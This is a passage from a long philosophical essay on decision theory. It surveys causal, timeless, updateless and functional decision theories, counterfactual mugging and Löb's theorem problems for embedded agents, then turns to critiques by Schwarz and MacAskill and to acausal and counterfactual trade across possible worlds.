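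Another commenter points out that a lover with a microphysical description of Sinhababu and enough technology could build him. He, or at least someone exactly like him, would then wake up in her world. No one would cross between worlds. She would assemble atoms to match the description, so every cause would be in her world. From her point of view, a hypothetical person would have entered physical reality because she built him.

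Sinhababu reports that his posture straightened when he thought of his possible girlfriend watching him. His own thought caused the change. He told Linch that nobody can interact causally with anything outside their own world, and that he had "kind of" come to believe Lewis's theory through wishful thinking.

### Whether nonexistent beings have moral claims

Sinhababu also argued that leaving a possible girlfriend for an actual one is not cruel. Asking whether it is cruel assumes that one can be cruel to a merely possible person, and there is an argument for extending moral concern even to beings that do not exist. People once cared only about their own families and tribes, but have gradually come to care about foreigners, animals and perhaps digital minds, and their concern might reasonably widen again. We judge that bats exist by checking whether they fit our memories and our picture of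 the world, and a creature in a merely possible world would pass the same check if it applied it to itself. On this argument, the distinction between existing and not existing reflects how our brains work, and favouring beings that exist from our point of view is a prejudice like favouring our own species. The most radical version extends moral concern to logically impossible beings too.

The comparison with species fails because a neglected pig exists and suffers from the neglect. A merely possible creature would pass the check only in the sense that, if it existed, it would believe that it did. No one actually holds that belief, just as no one is in pain when a doctor says that an operation without anaesthetic would have hurt. The philosopher Richard Chappell similarly argues that possible people cannot be the source of our reasons to create them, because there is no "them" for the reasons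 to come from.

A defender can answer by adopting the existence claim. If Lewis or Tegmark is right, the possible sufferers are real, but Adams's objection then applies, because their pain is in a world that our efforts cannot reach. The argument has a problem either way, unless our actions could make a difference to them without causing anything.

Impossible beings are an even worse case. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an impossible sufferer would be both in agony and perfectly content, before and after anyone tried to help her. Some logicians use systems in which a contradiction does not imply every statement, but an advocate would still have to explain what counts as an improvement for someone whose pain has both stopped and not stopped. Sinhababu considered impossible girlfriends but set them aside, saying his tastes were too conventional.

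None of this weakens our obligations to people who will exist later. A couple who know that a child conceived this month would live in constant pain have a strong reason to wait, because otherwise there will be a child in pain. The same reasoning applies to a programmer about to simulate someone in agony, if simulated minds can suffer. Unless the existence claim is true, Moravec's programmer causes the suffering he believes he is only observing.

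### What a description leaves out

Ana can influence Ben only if something about him depends on what she decides. Lewis, Moravec and Tegmark proposed worlds where he could live, but existing in one of them does not make him depend on her, and she cannot create the dependence by describing him in more detail. The example of the calculators on Mars and Venus suggests that shared reasoning could connect them. If Ben carried out the same reasoning as Ana, instead of merely matching a description she had written, anyone who learned her conclusion would also learn his. Whether Ana should consider this when she decides is a question about rational choice, which belief in other worlds does not settle. Lewis firmly believed in other worlds, and he still thought it rational to rat on a partner who reasons exactly as you do.

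## Decision theories that treat a choice as the output of a computation, 2006 to 2019

Lewis ratted because he thought people should choose only on the basis of what their choices cause. The computer scientist Gary Drescher rejected that principle without positing any world beyond the physical one. In *Good and Real* (2006), he tried to reconcile choice, consciousness and ethics with a deterministic universe, where each state of the world fixes the next. He revisited the main examples in a 2009 talk, "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation".

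### Choosing when everything is fixed

Drescher asked his audience to imagine a simulated world whose program fixes everything that happens in it. A creature in this world stands between a piece of fruit and a cliff. It works out what would happen if it went each way, then walks to the fruit. The program guaranteed this from the start, but Drescher thinks the creature still made a choice, because choosing means comparing the results of possible actions and acting on the comparison. Similarly, a calculator still adds two numbers even though arithmetic has already fixed the sum.

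He then argued that people have a choice about some things they cannot cause. Suppose our universe is deterministic too, and consider its state a billion years ago. The laws of physics, applied to that state, imply either that Drescher's right hand is up now or that it isn't. If he wants them to imply that it is up, he only has to raise it. Raising it doesn't change the past, but he can then be sure that the past was as he wanted.

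Drescher's hand-raising example proves little on its own. A woman who becomes president makes it true that her mother gave birth to a future president, but nobody thinks this gives her power over her own birth. In Newcomb's problem, however, money depends on the fact about the past. The predictor examined an earlier state of the world, worked out which act it would lead to, and filled the box accordingly. Drescher concludes that the agent should take one box for the same reason he would raise his hand. A causal theorist can accept Drescher's account of hand-raising and still deny that an act's match with the past is a reason to perform it.

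In another version of the puzzle, both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent seeing a million dollars in the large box, and fills it only if the simulated agent leaves the thousand behind. The real agent then sees the million. Drescher thinks she should still leave the thousand. He admitted that he could not make this convincing in a short talk, but pointed out that someone who would take both boxes never gets to see the million. The talk also did not include a theory of what "would be the case if" means here. Drescher said his book sketches one that could be seen as a modified form of the view that acts count as evidence, and he hoped that work by Yudkowsky and others would lead to a more rigorous theory.

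### An abstract computation in a causal diagram

Yudkowsky started from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for answering "what if" questions. Pearl draws the world as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. *Decision theory*, a 2009 LessWrong post, uses the example of a beach, where the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To find out how many would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, one sets the weather to "sunny", ignores the season, leaves the day at Wednesday and recalculates attendance.

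An agent can compare her own options the same way, but she first has to decide which part of the diagram to set. The post describes three possibilities, which lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against a distant agent who runs the same computation but has never examined her.

| What the agent imagines changing | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
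| Her act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| The brain or circuits that produce it | Takes one box | Defects |
| The output of the computation they carry out | Takes one box | Cooperates |

If an agent varies only her act, the prediction stays the same. If she varies her brain, the prediction changes too, because the predictor scanned it, but the distant agent's choice does not. Only varying the computation's output changes her act, the prediction and the distant agent's choice. The post labels that part of the diagram a "Platonic mathematical computation", which gave an abstract object a place in practical reasoning.

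The third option is Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. As he put it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, one should choose as though controlling the output of the abstract computation one implements, wherever else it runs. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, developed the idea at length. The formula in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* tells the agent to pick the act *a* with the highest value of

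Σ *U*(*o*) × *P*(this computation outputs *a* □→ *o*)

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, *U*(*o*) is how good an outcome is, and the boxed arrow means "if the first were so, the second would be". The probability also takes into account what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. A causal theorist would write "I do *a*" where Yudkowsky writes "this computation outputs *a*".

Correlation alone doesn't satisfy the formula. A commenter under the *Decision theory* post imagined a predictor who predicts only by looking at people's foreheads. Everyone with a red dot has a brain defect that makes them take one box, and everyone with a blue dot has a working brain and has so far taken both. This predictor would have an excellent record, but her predictions wouldn't depend on anyone's reasoning, so a timeless agent would take both boxes.

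### Wei Dai's programs

Wei Dai, a programmer, did without the diagram in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2009. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and must return an output. Every program that calls S, or a logically equivalent procedure, with that input will get the same output. Wei Dai suggests treating the physical universe as one of these programs. The AI should find where its output affects the programs it cares about, work out how those programs would run for each possible output, and return the output that leads to the best runs.

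An ordinary Bayesian reasoner discards possibilities as evidence rules them out. Wei Dai's algorithm keeps them all but usually gives the same answers. In one of his examples, an AI must estimate the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, so the first answer should be 5/10. If the first ball was red, the next answer should be 4/9. Wei Dai's AI also answers 4/9, because its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects only the runs in which the first ball is red. The two methods differ when an answer given in one situation also affects another.

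McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a later version. Let *f* be a policy, meaning a complete list of which output to return for each input. Then

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where the sum runs over all possible histories *E*, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of a history if the algorithm follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how good that history is. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest total and looks up its entry for the input it has received. This is updateless choice, choosing the policy that is best as judged before one learns which situation one is in.

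Choosing a whole policy at once fixes a flaw in Wei Dai's first version, which chose outputs one at a time. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms 1 and 2, and each gets $10 if they press different buttons. Neither copy can work out the best button for its own room without also settling which button the other presses. The policy "left in room 1, right in room 2" earns each copy $10 every time.

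Wei Dai proposed applying his theory to all mathematical structures by default, because we can't rule out that they all exist physically, as Tegmark supposed, and because we might care about them directly, whether or not they do. An AI built this way would try to improve the whole of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions. It could not make 9 prime, but events in any structure that contained its algorithm would depend on the algorithm's output.

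Wei Dai's account offers an answer to Adams's objection that the same children drown in reality as a whole whatever the woman at the pond does. On this account, her algorithm gives the same output in every structure where it receives the same input, so she wades in either in all of these structures or in none. If she had walked on, mathematical reality as a whole would have contained more drowned children. Someone who believes in all these structures and cares about everyone in them therefore has a reason to act that Lewis could not offer. But this answer works only if it makes sense to ask what would have been true had she walked on, when it is a mathematical fact that her algorithm's output is to wade in.

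### Counterfactual mugging

Five months before Wei Dai's post, Nesov had published a case in which the updateless agent does something that looks foolish. In his *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor called Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you knew nothing about the game until now.

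Judged from before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- Pay when asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Paying is a pure loss of $100 when judged after the toss. Wei Dai wrote the game as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent whose policy is to pay ends with nothing after an unlucky toss and $10,100 after a lucky one, an average of $5,050. A refuser always keeps $100, so the difference is again $4,950. Paying can be a good policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. It costs $50 on average, so with these sums it is better than refusing if being a payer raises the chance of the reward on heads by more than one percentage point.

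According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, and timeless decision theory gives no definite answer. An updateless agent pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the first two kinds of agent would have accepted the deal if Omega had offered it before the coin toss, so they would pay to bind themselves in advance, knowing they would later regret being bound.

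One early commenter proposed a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, then before the agent meets either, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is therefore better when *p* is below about 33%. An agent using updateless choice would do exactly this calculation, so the example doesn't refute the theory. But the result depends on how likely each being is, and the agent has no obvious source for those probabilities when both beings are hypothetical.

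### Whether the other side of the coin must exist

A payer seems to give up real money for a world that did not happen. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could make sense of this. On that interpretation, a coin toss that depends on a quantum event comes up heads in some branches of the universe and tails in others, so the payer loses $100 in one branch while another version of her receives $10,000 in another. Nesov ruled out this explanation in a postscript by stipulating that the coin lands tails in almost all branches, so that almost no version of her receives the reward. He still asked whether paying was the winning choice.

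Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and pays out if the digit is even. Someone who doesn't know the digit will give odd and even equal chances and calculate the same expected gain of $4,950. But if the digit is odd, it is odd in every possible world and mathematical structure, so even Tegmark's multiverse would contain no place where Omega pays. Anyone who would still hand over the $100 is following a plan that looked good before she knew the digit, and belief in other worlds can't be her reason.

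In a version that looks fairer, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. A payer leaves with $9,900 every time, and a refuser leaves with nothing. The payer let a prediction about a situation that didn't happen guide her, but she receives the money in this world, so it is harder to accuse her of wasting money on one that doesn't exist. A causal theorist can still answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that the prediction doesn't depend on what she does now, so she would have been $100 richer if she had refused.

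Even in Nesov's original case, there may be a causal reason to pay. If Omega predicts people by simulating them in detail, someone who hears its request cannot be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her paying would cause Omega to reward the real person. This argument works only if Omega predicts in that way and simulations can think.

Another reading does not require the heads branch to exist. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of such choices as cooperation with one's past self. Before the toss you would have promised to pay if anyone had asked, so you act as if you had. A commenter on Wei Dai's post arrived at a similar rule for machines, "do what my creator would want me to do". A programmer writing the AI before the toss would want it to pay. Defenders of this reading still have to explain why a promise that nobody made should bind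 anyone.

### The 2009 exchange about the "physical world"

In the comments on the *Decision theory* post, Wei Dai expressed a more radical view of reality than his theory required. One participant wrote that "platonic computation" had begun to sound like "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Wei Dai replied that his theory used the concept and seemed to work, at least on toy problems.

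Nesov disagreed. He could imagine a computation as a process running on his PC or in his head, but he distrusted the idea of a computation with no particular location. He argued that all the abstract mathematics anyone has ever observed was somewhere, and that the agreement between its many instances is one more regularity in the world. Explaining that agreement by a hidden realm of mathematical truths seemed to him "a kind of modern dualism".

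Wei Dai replied that there is no dualism if only mathematics exists. He asked why anyone should infer from their observations that they live in a physical world rather than a mathematical one. He also asked why, if particles moving in a certain pattern can cause a conscious experience, the same pattern couldn't be conscious as an abstract object. Another participant saw no difference between the two kinds of world. Wei Dai explained that his question was rhetorical, because he considered the phrase "physical world" meaningless. Someone suggested replacing it with "Hubble volume that we inhabit", roughly the part of space we can observe.

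Nesov answered that when two plants look alike, we don't need to call them instances of a Platonic plant, because someone can compare them directly and find that they match. He wanted to compare reasoners in the same way. Treating them as instances of a shared abstract object hides the work of comparison, which is sometimes impossible. No general method exists, for example, for finding out whether two programs always give the same outputs. Wei Dai said he wasn't sure he agreed completely but had no objections. He thought part of the disagreement was verbal. Nesov had taken "platonic computation" to mean the mathematical object that a program stands for, while Yudkowsky and others meant a mind's workings described without its physics.

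A physicalist can answer Wei Dai's question about particles without relying on wording, by saying that patterns produce experience only when something carries them out. A recipe has the same steps whether or not anyone cooks it, but it feeds people only when someone does. Dai's own position also undermines the claim that hypothetical minds are entering the physical world, because if "physical world" means nothing, no mind can be outside it or enter it. Nesov wrote in 2023 of humanity breaching the boundary of its realm, but in 2009 he had warned against believing in a hidden world on the other side.

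### Supposing that a sum had a different answer

An agent following any of these theories has to suppose that her computation returns an output it doesn't. If deciding is a computation, that is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 7335 instead of 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, while the researchers who build these theories usually call it a logical counterfactual. The usual way to assess a "what if" is to consider the most similar possible world where it is true, but there is no possible world where 6288 + 1048 equals 7335.

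*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a case where this goes badly wrong. An agent that knows its own program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The program searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the five yields more, the agent takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five.

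1. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".
2. Suppose there is a proof of *P*. The agent finds it and takes the five.
3. *P* is then true. The agent does get $5, and since it doesn't take the ten, the second half counts as true in standard logic, where a false condition implies anything.
4. A proof of *P* would therefore guarantee that *P* is true, and the agent's own system of logic is strong enough to prove this.
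5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any statement for which one can prove such a guarantee can itself be proved. There is therefore a proof of *P*, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

The agent has proved a true statement that is useless for making decisions. Making it slightly unsure of its own behaviour doesn't reliably help. It might believe that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and so expect the other effects of that damage if it turns right. It would then keep turning left for a bad reason. Forcing it to try each action occasionally would teach it the real consequences over many similar games, but would help little in a game it plays once.

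Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, tried to base such reasoning on diagrams like Yudkowsky's and, separately, on a search for proofs. Yudkowsky gave a more general defence in the comments on *What Program Are You*. He conceded that his theory assumes a "magic module" for reasoning about impossible worlds, but argued that everyday reasoning about logic needs one too. His argument has some force, since mathematicians often reason sensibly from conjectures that turn out to be false. But a mathematician who reaches a contradiction can stop there, because she wanted to know whether the conjecture was true. An agent still has to work out how much money she would have had in the impossible world.

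Researchers were still working on updateless decision theory in 2025. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of it and ask when agents that use them would keep their properties over time. Earlier work on that question required agents to prove that their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this approach. *Understanding Trust* sketches answers using agents that reason with probabilities instead.

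### Whether it pays to be this kind of agent

Yudkowsky later replaced timeless decision theory with functional decision theory, which he and Nate Soares presented in 2017. Under the new theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this usually requires her to suppose something impossible, and that the theory never specifies how to work out what would follow. He suggests that she instead suppose something that could have been true, such as having a different brain or disposition. She would then not need an abstract function, but she would have to explain why a distant twin's brain should change along with hers.

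Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children. He ends up miserable, while a causal decision theorist in the same position would have no children and be content.

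William MacAskill's 2019 essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have left it empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though it contains the bomb.

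A policy of going left saves $100 almost every time and kills the player once in 10²⁴ games. Before the game, that policy is worth adopting for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. Defenders of the theory argue that a way of deciding should be judged over all the situations in which someone might use it, and that a person who goes left will almost certainly never see a bomb. But the person in MacAskill's example has already seen the bomb, so she would die for a policy that benefits only versions of her in situations she knows she is not in.

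Nesov's payer is in the same position, though she loses only $100. Someone who believes that those other versions of her exist may see burning to death as a sacrifice for them. Without that belief, she needs another reason to stick to the policy, and few people will think a promise they never made is reason enough to burn to death. Defenders and critics still disagree. In August 2025 someone argued in the title of a LessWrong post that critiques of functional decision theory "often stem from confusion about Newcomblike problems".

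### Which algorithm a machine runs

MacAskill's other main objection concerns the step from physical things to computations. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours would not, and omits it wherever ours would. If the sign means the same in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If its users read the sign the other way round, both machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the physical processes themselves determines which description is right, only how people interpret them.

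Under timeless and functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were setting her algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. If there is no fact about where it runs, these theories can't determine what she should do. Moravec's clock raised the same difficulty, because a complicated enough table can map its ticking to any computation.

*What Program Are You* contains an earlier form of the objection, by the economist Robin Hanson, and Yudkowsky's reply also uses a calculator. Someone who types 3 + 3 and sees a 6 has to decide whether to learn a fact about arithmetic or a fact about what circuits of that design display. She faces this question whether or not she holds a special decision theory, and people handle such cases well enough in practice. An agent who sees 6 on our calculator can be confident that the foreign one will show −6 for the same sum, as long as she has a reliable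 way to infer one display from the other. She doesn't need to decide whether the two machines run the same algorithm.

That seems a good answer for calculators, and it also deals with Moravec's clock, whose table predicts only what its author already knew. The answer works less well for people. Two chess players may follow the same opening line because both worked out the moves, or because one did and the other memorized a book. A timeless agent has to tell these cases apart, just as she has to distinguish a predictor who models her reasoning from one who looks at her forehead. Real people fall somewhere in between, and no one has produced an accepted measure of how closely another person's reasoning must resemble hers before she may treat both choices as her own. Drescher had already called it an open question in 2009 whether his argument for cooperation still works among people who are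 not perfectly rational.

### Platonism or a way of keeping track

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks platonism about mathematics into three claims: that mathematical objects exist, that they are abstract, and that they are independent of intelligent agents and what they say and think. Decision theorists who put a computation into their diagrams rely on something like the third claim, since an agent cannot change the result of a sum by wishing, and a distant twin who reasons correctly will reach the same result. These theorists don't need the claim that mathematical objects exist. Nesov's method, which compares two reasoners directly, supports the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, and a fictionalist can use the abstract computation as sailors use the equator, even though there is no line on the sea.

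Platonism also would not solve any of the problems that critics have raised. Even if every computation exists outside space and time, an agent still has to find out which one her brain is carrying out, and she still has no account of what would follow if that computation had a different output. Platonism might even make the second problem look worse, since it is strange to imagine an eternal and unchanging object changing.

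The existence claim matters more to Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should weigh all mathematical structures. Unlike Newcomb's predictor or a twin, a program that nobody runs adds nothing to the total in McAllister's formula unless the agent gives it some weight, either because she thinks it may exist or because she cares about it anyway. The formula takes these weights as inputs and does not determine them.

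## Bargains with agents who may not exist, 2010 to 2018

In acausal trade, an agent gives something up in her own world in return for a favour that only the other party can deliver, in a place she will never see. Giving weight to a program that nobody runs can therefore leave her worse off, because if there is no other party, she seems to have given something up for nothing.

### How a trade without contact would work

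LessWrong's reference page *Acausal Trade* describes two agents, one of which values time and the other space. Either may find itself in a world with plenty of what the other wants. The same bargain is easier to picture with two civilisations in separate universes. The gardeners want gardens to exist, anywhere at all, but their planet has much metal and little soil. The machinists want machines to exist, anywhere at all, but live on fertile plains with hardly any metal. By giving up one garden, the gardeners could build two machines. By giving up one machine, the machinists could plant two gardens. If both sides did so, each would end up ahead by one of the things it wants. They can't sign a contract, so the gardeners have to reason their way to it:

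1. They ask what other agents might exist, and decide that machinists on fertile planets are fairly likely.
2. They notice that they could build machines cheaply, and that the machinists could plant gardens cheaply.
3. They realise that the machinists, if they exist, may be thinking about gardeners in the same way.
4. They estimate how far the machinists' decision depends on their own.
5. They build the machines if they expect more than one extra garden in return.

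Gardeners who care only about gardens they can walk in have no reason to start such a bargain. The reference page argues that wider concern is possible because people are troubled by the suffering of strangers in distant countries, and even of people long dead. This shows that people can care about events they cannot influence, but not how much they would give up for them.

The fourth step is the hardest, and there are two ways to attempt it. One is for the gardeners to model the machinists' thinking. Caspar Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that this could create an endless loop, because predicting the machinists means predicting what they predict about the gardeners, and so on. Some computer programs can escape the loop by proving theorems about each other's code. The other way requires only that the two sides think alike. Each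 can then treat its own conclusion as evidence of the other's, an idea the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality in 1983.

Oesterheld illustrates it with a simplified version of a game that Hofstadter devised. Twenty people each send in a letter, "C" or "D", without consulting one another. C gives every other player $2, and D gives the sender $5. D pays the sender more whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if all twenty send C and only $5 if all twenty send D. Hofstadter hoped that players who knew one another to be rational would see this and send C. When he tried a similar game with friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. If clever people from one social circle reason so differently about the same choice, the gardeners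 should be cautious about assuming that machinists think as they do.

### The break-even point

Suppose a favour costs the giver 1 unit and the return favour is worth 2. Let *p* be the probability that the other party exists. Let *d* be the dependence between the two choices, meaning how much doing the favour raises the probability that an existing partner returns it. The expected gain is

2 × *p* × *d* − 1

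and it is positive only if *p* × *d* is greater than one half. With *p* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.6, the product is 0.54 and the trade is just worthwhile. With both at 0.7, it is 0.49 and the trade loses slightly, even though the partner probably exists and the dependence is strong. A causal decision theorist sets *d* at zero for any partner she cannot affect, and never trades.

Optimistic accounts tend to neglect *d*. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a recent LessWrong post, imagines a historian who learns of a vanished civilisation that cared about apples in particular places. She thinks its descendants would give fifty dollars to her favourite charity if she left an apple in the right spot, so she leaves one. A commenter objects that the apple causes the donation, so half of the trade is causal. If the descendants could never find the apple, they would be donating because they expected her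 to leave one, and she could keep the apple and still get the donation. She has a reason to leave it only if their expectation depends on what she actually does, so she has none if they would certainly donate anyway or would never donate.

### Partners somewhere in a large universe

Oesterheld's argument requires the other party to exist, and he looks to physics for reasons to think it does. He cites Tegmark's 2003 judgment that the simplest and most popular cosmological model was spatially infinite. Such a universe would contain a great many civilisations beyond the reach of any signal. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would add more. He is warier of the view that every possible world exists, because then no action would seem better than any other, an objection Adams had raised against Lewis.

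His own example is an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an art lover already has plenty of art and could easily relieve suffering. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help the other's cause is evidence that the other will help too.

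In practice a stranger's decision will depend only weakly on ours, and Oesterheld relies on the large number of agents to make up for this. Suppose only one agent in ten thousand is correlated with us, but that still leaves a billion of them. If our cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

Whether those ten million benefit us depends on how many agents share our goals. Suppose there are two million agents, each with its own goals, and each helper picks one other agent at random to help. At 1% dependence, an agent who decides to help can expect about 20,000 more helpers than if she had decided not to, each with a one in two million chance of picking her. If a favour is worth 2 units to its recipient, she can expect to gain 0.02 units, but she gives up 1 to help. Adding more agents doesn't improve this, because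 the number of possible recipients grows as fast as the number of helpers.

The same two million agents could instead be divided between two causes, with a million wanting less suffering and a million wanting more art. A suffering reducer who decides to help the other side should then expect about 10,000 art lovers to switch to relieving suffering, a gain of 2 units each, and about 10,000 of her own allies to switch to art, a loss of 1 unit each. She also gives up 1 unit herself, so suffering reduction gains 9,999 units overall. A large universe can therefore make weak dependence worth acting on, provided many agents share her goals and she cares about what they achieve in places she'll never see.

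An agent doesn't have to help those who could help her in return. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld explains that agent X may help Y, who can do nothing for X, because this makes it more likely that others in X's position will help X. X doesn't need to check that they do. Isolation between universes even has an advantage, because agents who can't learn what the others chose can still treat their own choices as evidence about them. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who reads the cards in Hofstadter's game. Just before a player posts her card to cooperate, he tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she may as well defect too.

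Some agents might respond to our cooperation by defecting. Oesterheld answers that not every pair of agents can be opposed in this way, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

A more serious difficulty is finding out what strangers want. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape values, and recommends moral reflection, tolerance of other value systems and cooperation here on Earth. Most people who favour these things have other reasons to, so the advice is safe but the theory adds little to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists follow-up work up to 2025 under a later name, evidential cooperation in large worlds, though the topic is not currently a research priority for the centre.

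Oesterheld would prefer a future AI to work out such compromises for itself, partly because it could stop compromising if it discovered that it was alone. Even an updateless agent could stop then, as long as nobody in the inhabited worlds makes their help depend on what that agent would do in an empty one.

### Partners who were only possible

In *Counterfactual trade*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, posting as owencb (2015), describes a bargain that requires less. Suppose a river floods Tom's house and spares his neighbour Rosa's. Both can easily imagine the flood going the other way. Rosa takes Tom in on the understanding that he would have taken her in if her house had flooded instead. She is trading with the Tom of that imagined flood, and her side of the trade is to help the real Tom.

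Cotton-Barratt thinks trades like this might explain the rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you, though he does not claim that people hold the rule for this reason. They might also explain why people feel more obliged to neighbours than to strangers. Rosa finds it easier to imagine changing places with Tom than with someone from a very different community, and she can expect that stranger to have the same difficulty. One commenter doubts that "changing places" always means anything, since a slaveowner and a slave in the nineteenth-century United States could not have swapped positions without becoming utterly different people. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the idea is underspecified, and suggests that a slaveowner could trade instead with a version of the slave who holds some other kind of power over him. But on this account, people with more power to return favours count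 for more, which is strange for an explanation of morality.

Another commenter asks how anyone can trade with a figment of her imagination. Cotton-Barratt gives two answers. The first is that in a large enough multiverse, the other Tom is a real person in a world where the river turned the other way. This makes the trade possible, but as a third commenter notices, it also makes it an ordinary acausal trade. The second answer is that acting as if one were trading with imagined people may be a convenient rule that leaves everyone better off when real people follow it. The benefit then comes from actual neighbours in later floods, and imagining Tom is a way to work out what to do.

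If there is no other world and no later flood, Rosa's reason to help Tom has to come from how things stood before the rain, when each house had an even chance of flooding. Taking in a flooded neighbour loses the host 1 unit, and shelter is worth 2 to the guest, so a policy of mutual help was worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1, or half a unit, to each of them. Once Tom's house has flooded, helping him is a loss of 1 for Rosa if she cares only about herself. The calculation has the same form as the one for counterfactual mugging, and it will persuade only someone who already accepts updateless choice.

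### Insurance against never having existed

Updateless choice can be extended to before anyone existed. Under this proposal, agents should keep to the bargain all possible agents would have made before learning which of them would be real. Everyone would then serve the same weighted mixture of all possible goals. The researcher Stuart Armstrong examined such "pre-existence" deals in a 2017 series of posts, also titled *Acausal Trade*, and rejected them.

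His argument depends on whether the agent profits from committing. An agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor gains by committing early to taking one box. Suppose instead that Omega announces there was an even chance that you would never have been born, and that someone with radically different and stupid values would have lived in your place. You have no reason to serve those values. You were not there to make the deal beforehand, when it might have looked attractive, and from the first moment of your existence it can only leave you worse off.

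Armstrong allows exceptions. Someone may benefit from agreeing to the deal if she suspects that she is a simulation, run to make the deal before the real person exists, or if she is surrounded by agents who enforce it. The deal is also worth making if Lewis's other worlds exist and we care about what happens in them. Armstrong adds that it is then no different from trading with a remote part of our own world.

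A table shows how the three kinds of partner compare when doing the favour means giving up 1, the return is worth 2 and the dependence is complete.

| The other party | Expected gain before anyone knows the facts | Expected gain when the moment comes to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly exists in a distant place | +1 | +1 |
| Had an even chance of being the one who pays | +0.5 | −1 |
| Had an even chance of existing instead of you | +0.5, but nobody is there to expect it | −1 |

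A defender of updateless choice can reply that the middle column is the right one to use even when nobody was there to use it. She then has to say which possible agents are party to the deal. If all conceivable goals count equally, for every agent who wants more gardens another wants fewer, so their preferences cancel out. For the deal to favour any action, she must give some possible agents more weight than others, with no experience of them to guide her.

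### When the return favour lands in a mathematical world

Suppose the machinists live in a world that is only a mathematical structure. If the existence claim is true, every such structure exists, and *p* is 1. Before the gardeners have a reason to trade, they still have to decide how much they value two gardens there. Let *w* be the value they place on one garden there, as a fraction of the value of a garden at home. They should trade only if *w* × *d* is more than one half. If *w* is 0.4, they shouldn't trade even with a perfectly reliable partner.

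The existence claim therefore settles much less than it seems to. A platonist may be sure that the machinists' world exists and still set *w* at zero, as Lewis in effect did for other worlds, while someone who denies that it exists may care a little about how things would go there. The machinists need a high enough *w* of their own, because they will plant no gardens unless they care about machines in a world that, to them, may be only mathematical. The gardeners must also weigh these machinists against equally possible ones who plant gardens only for civilisations that refuse to build machines.

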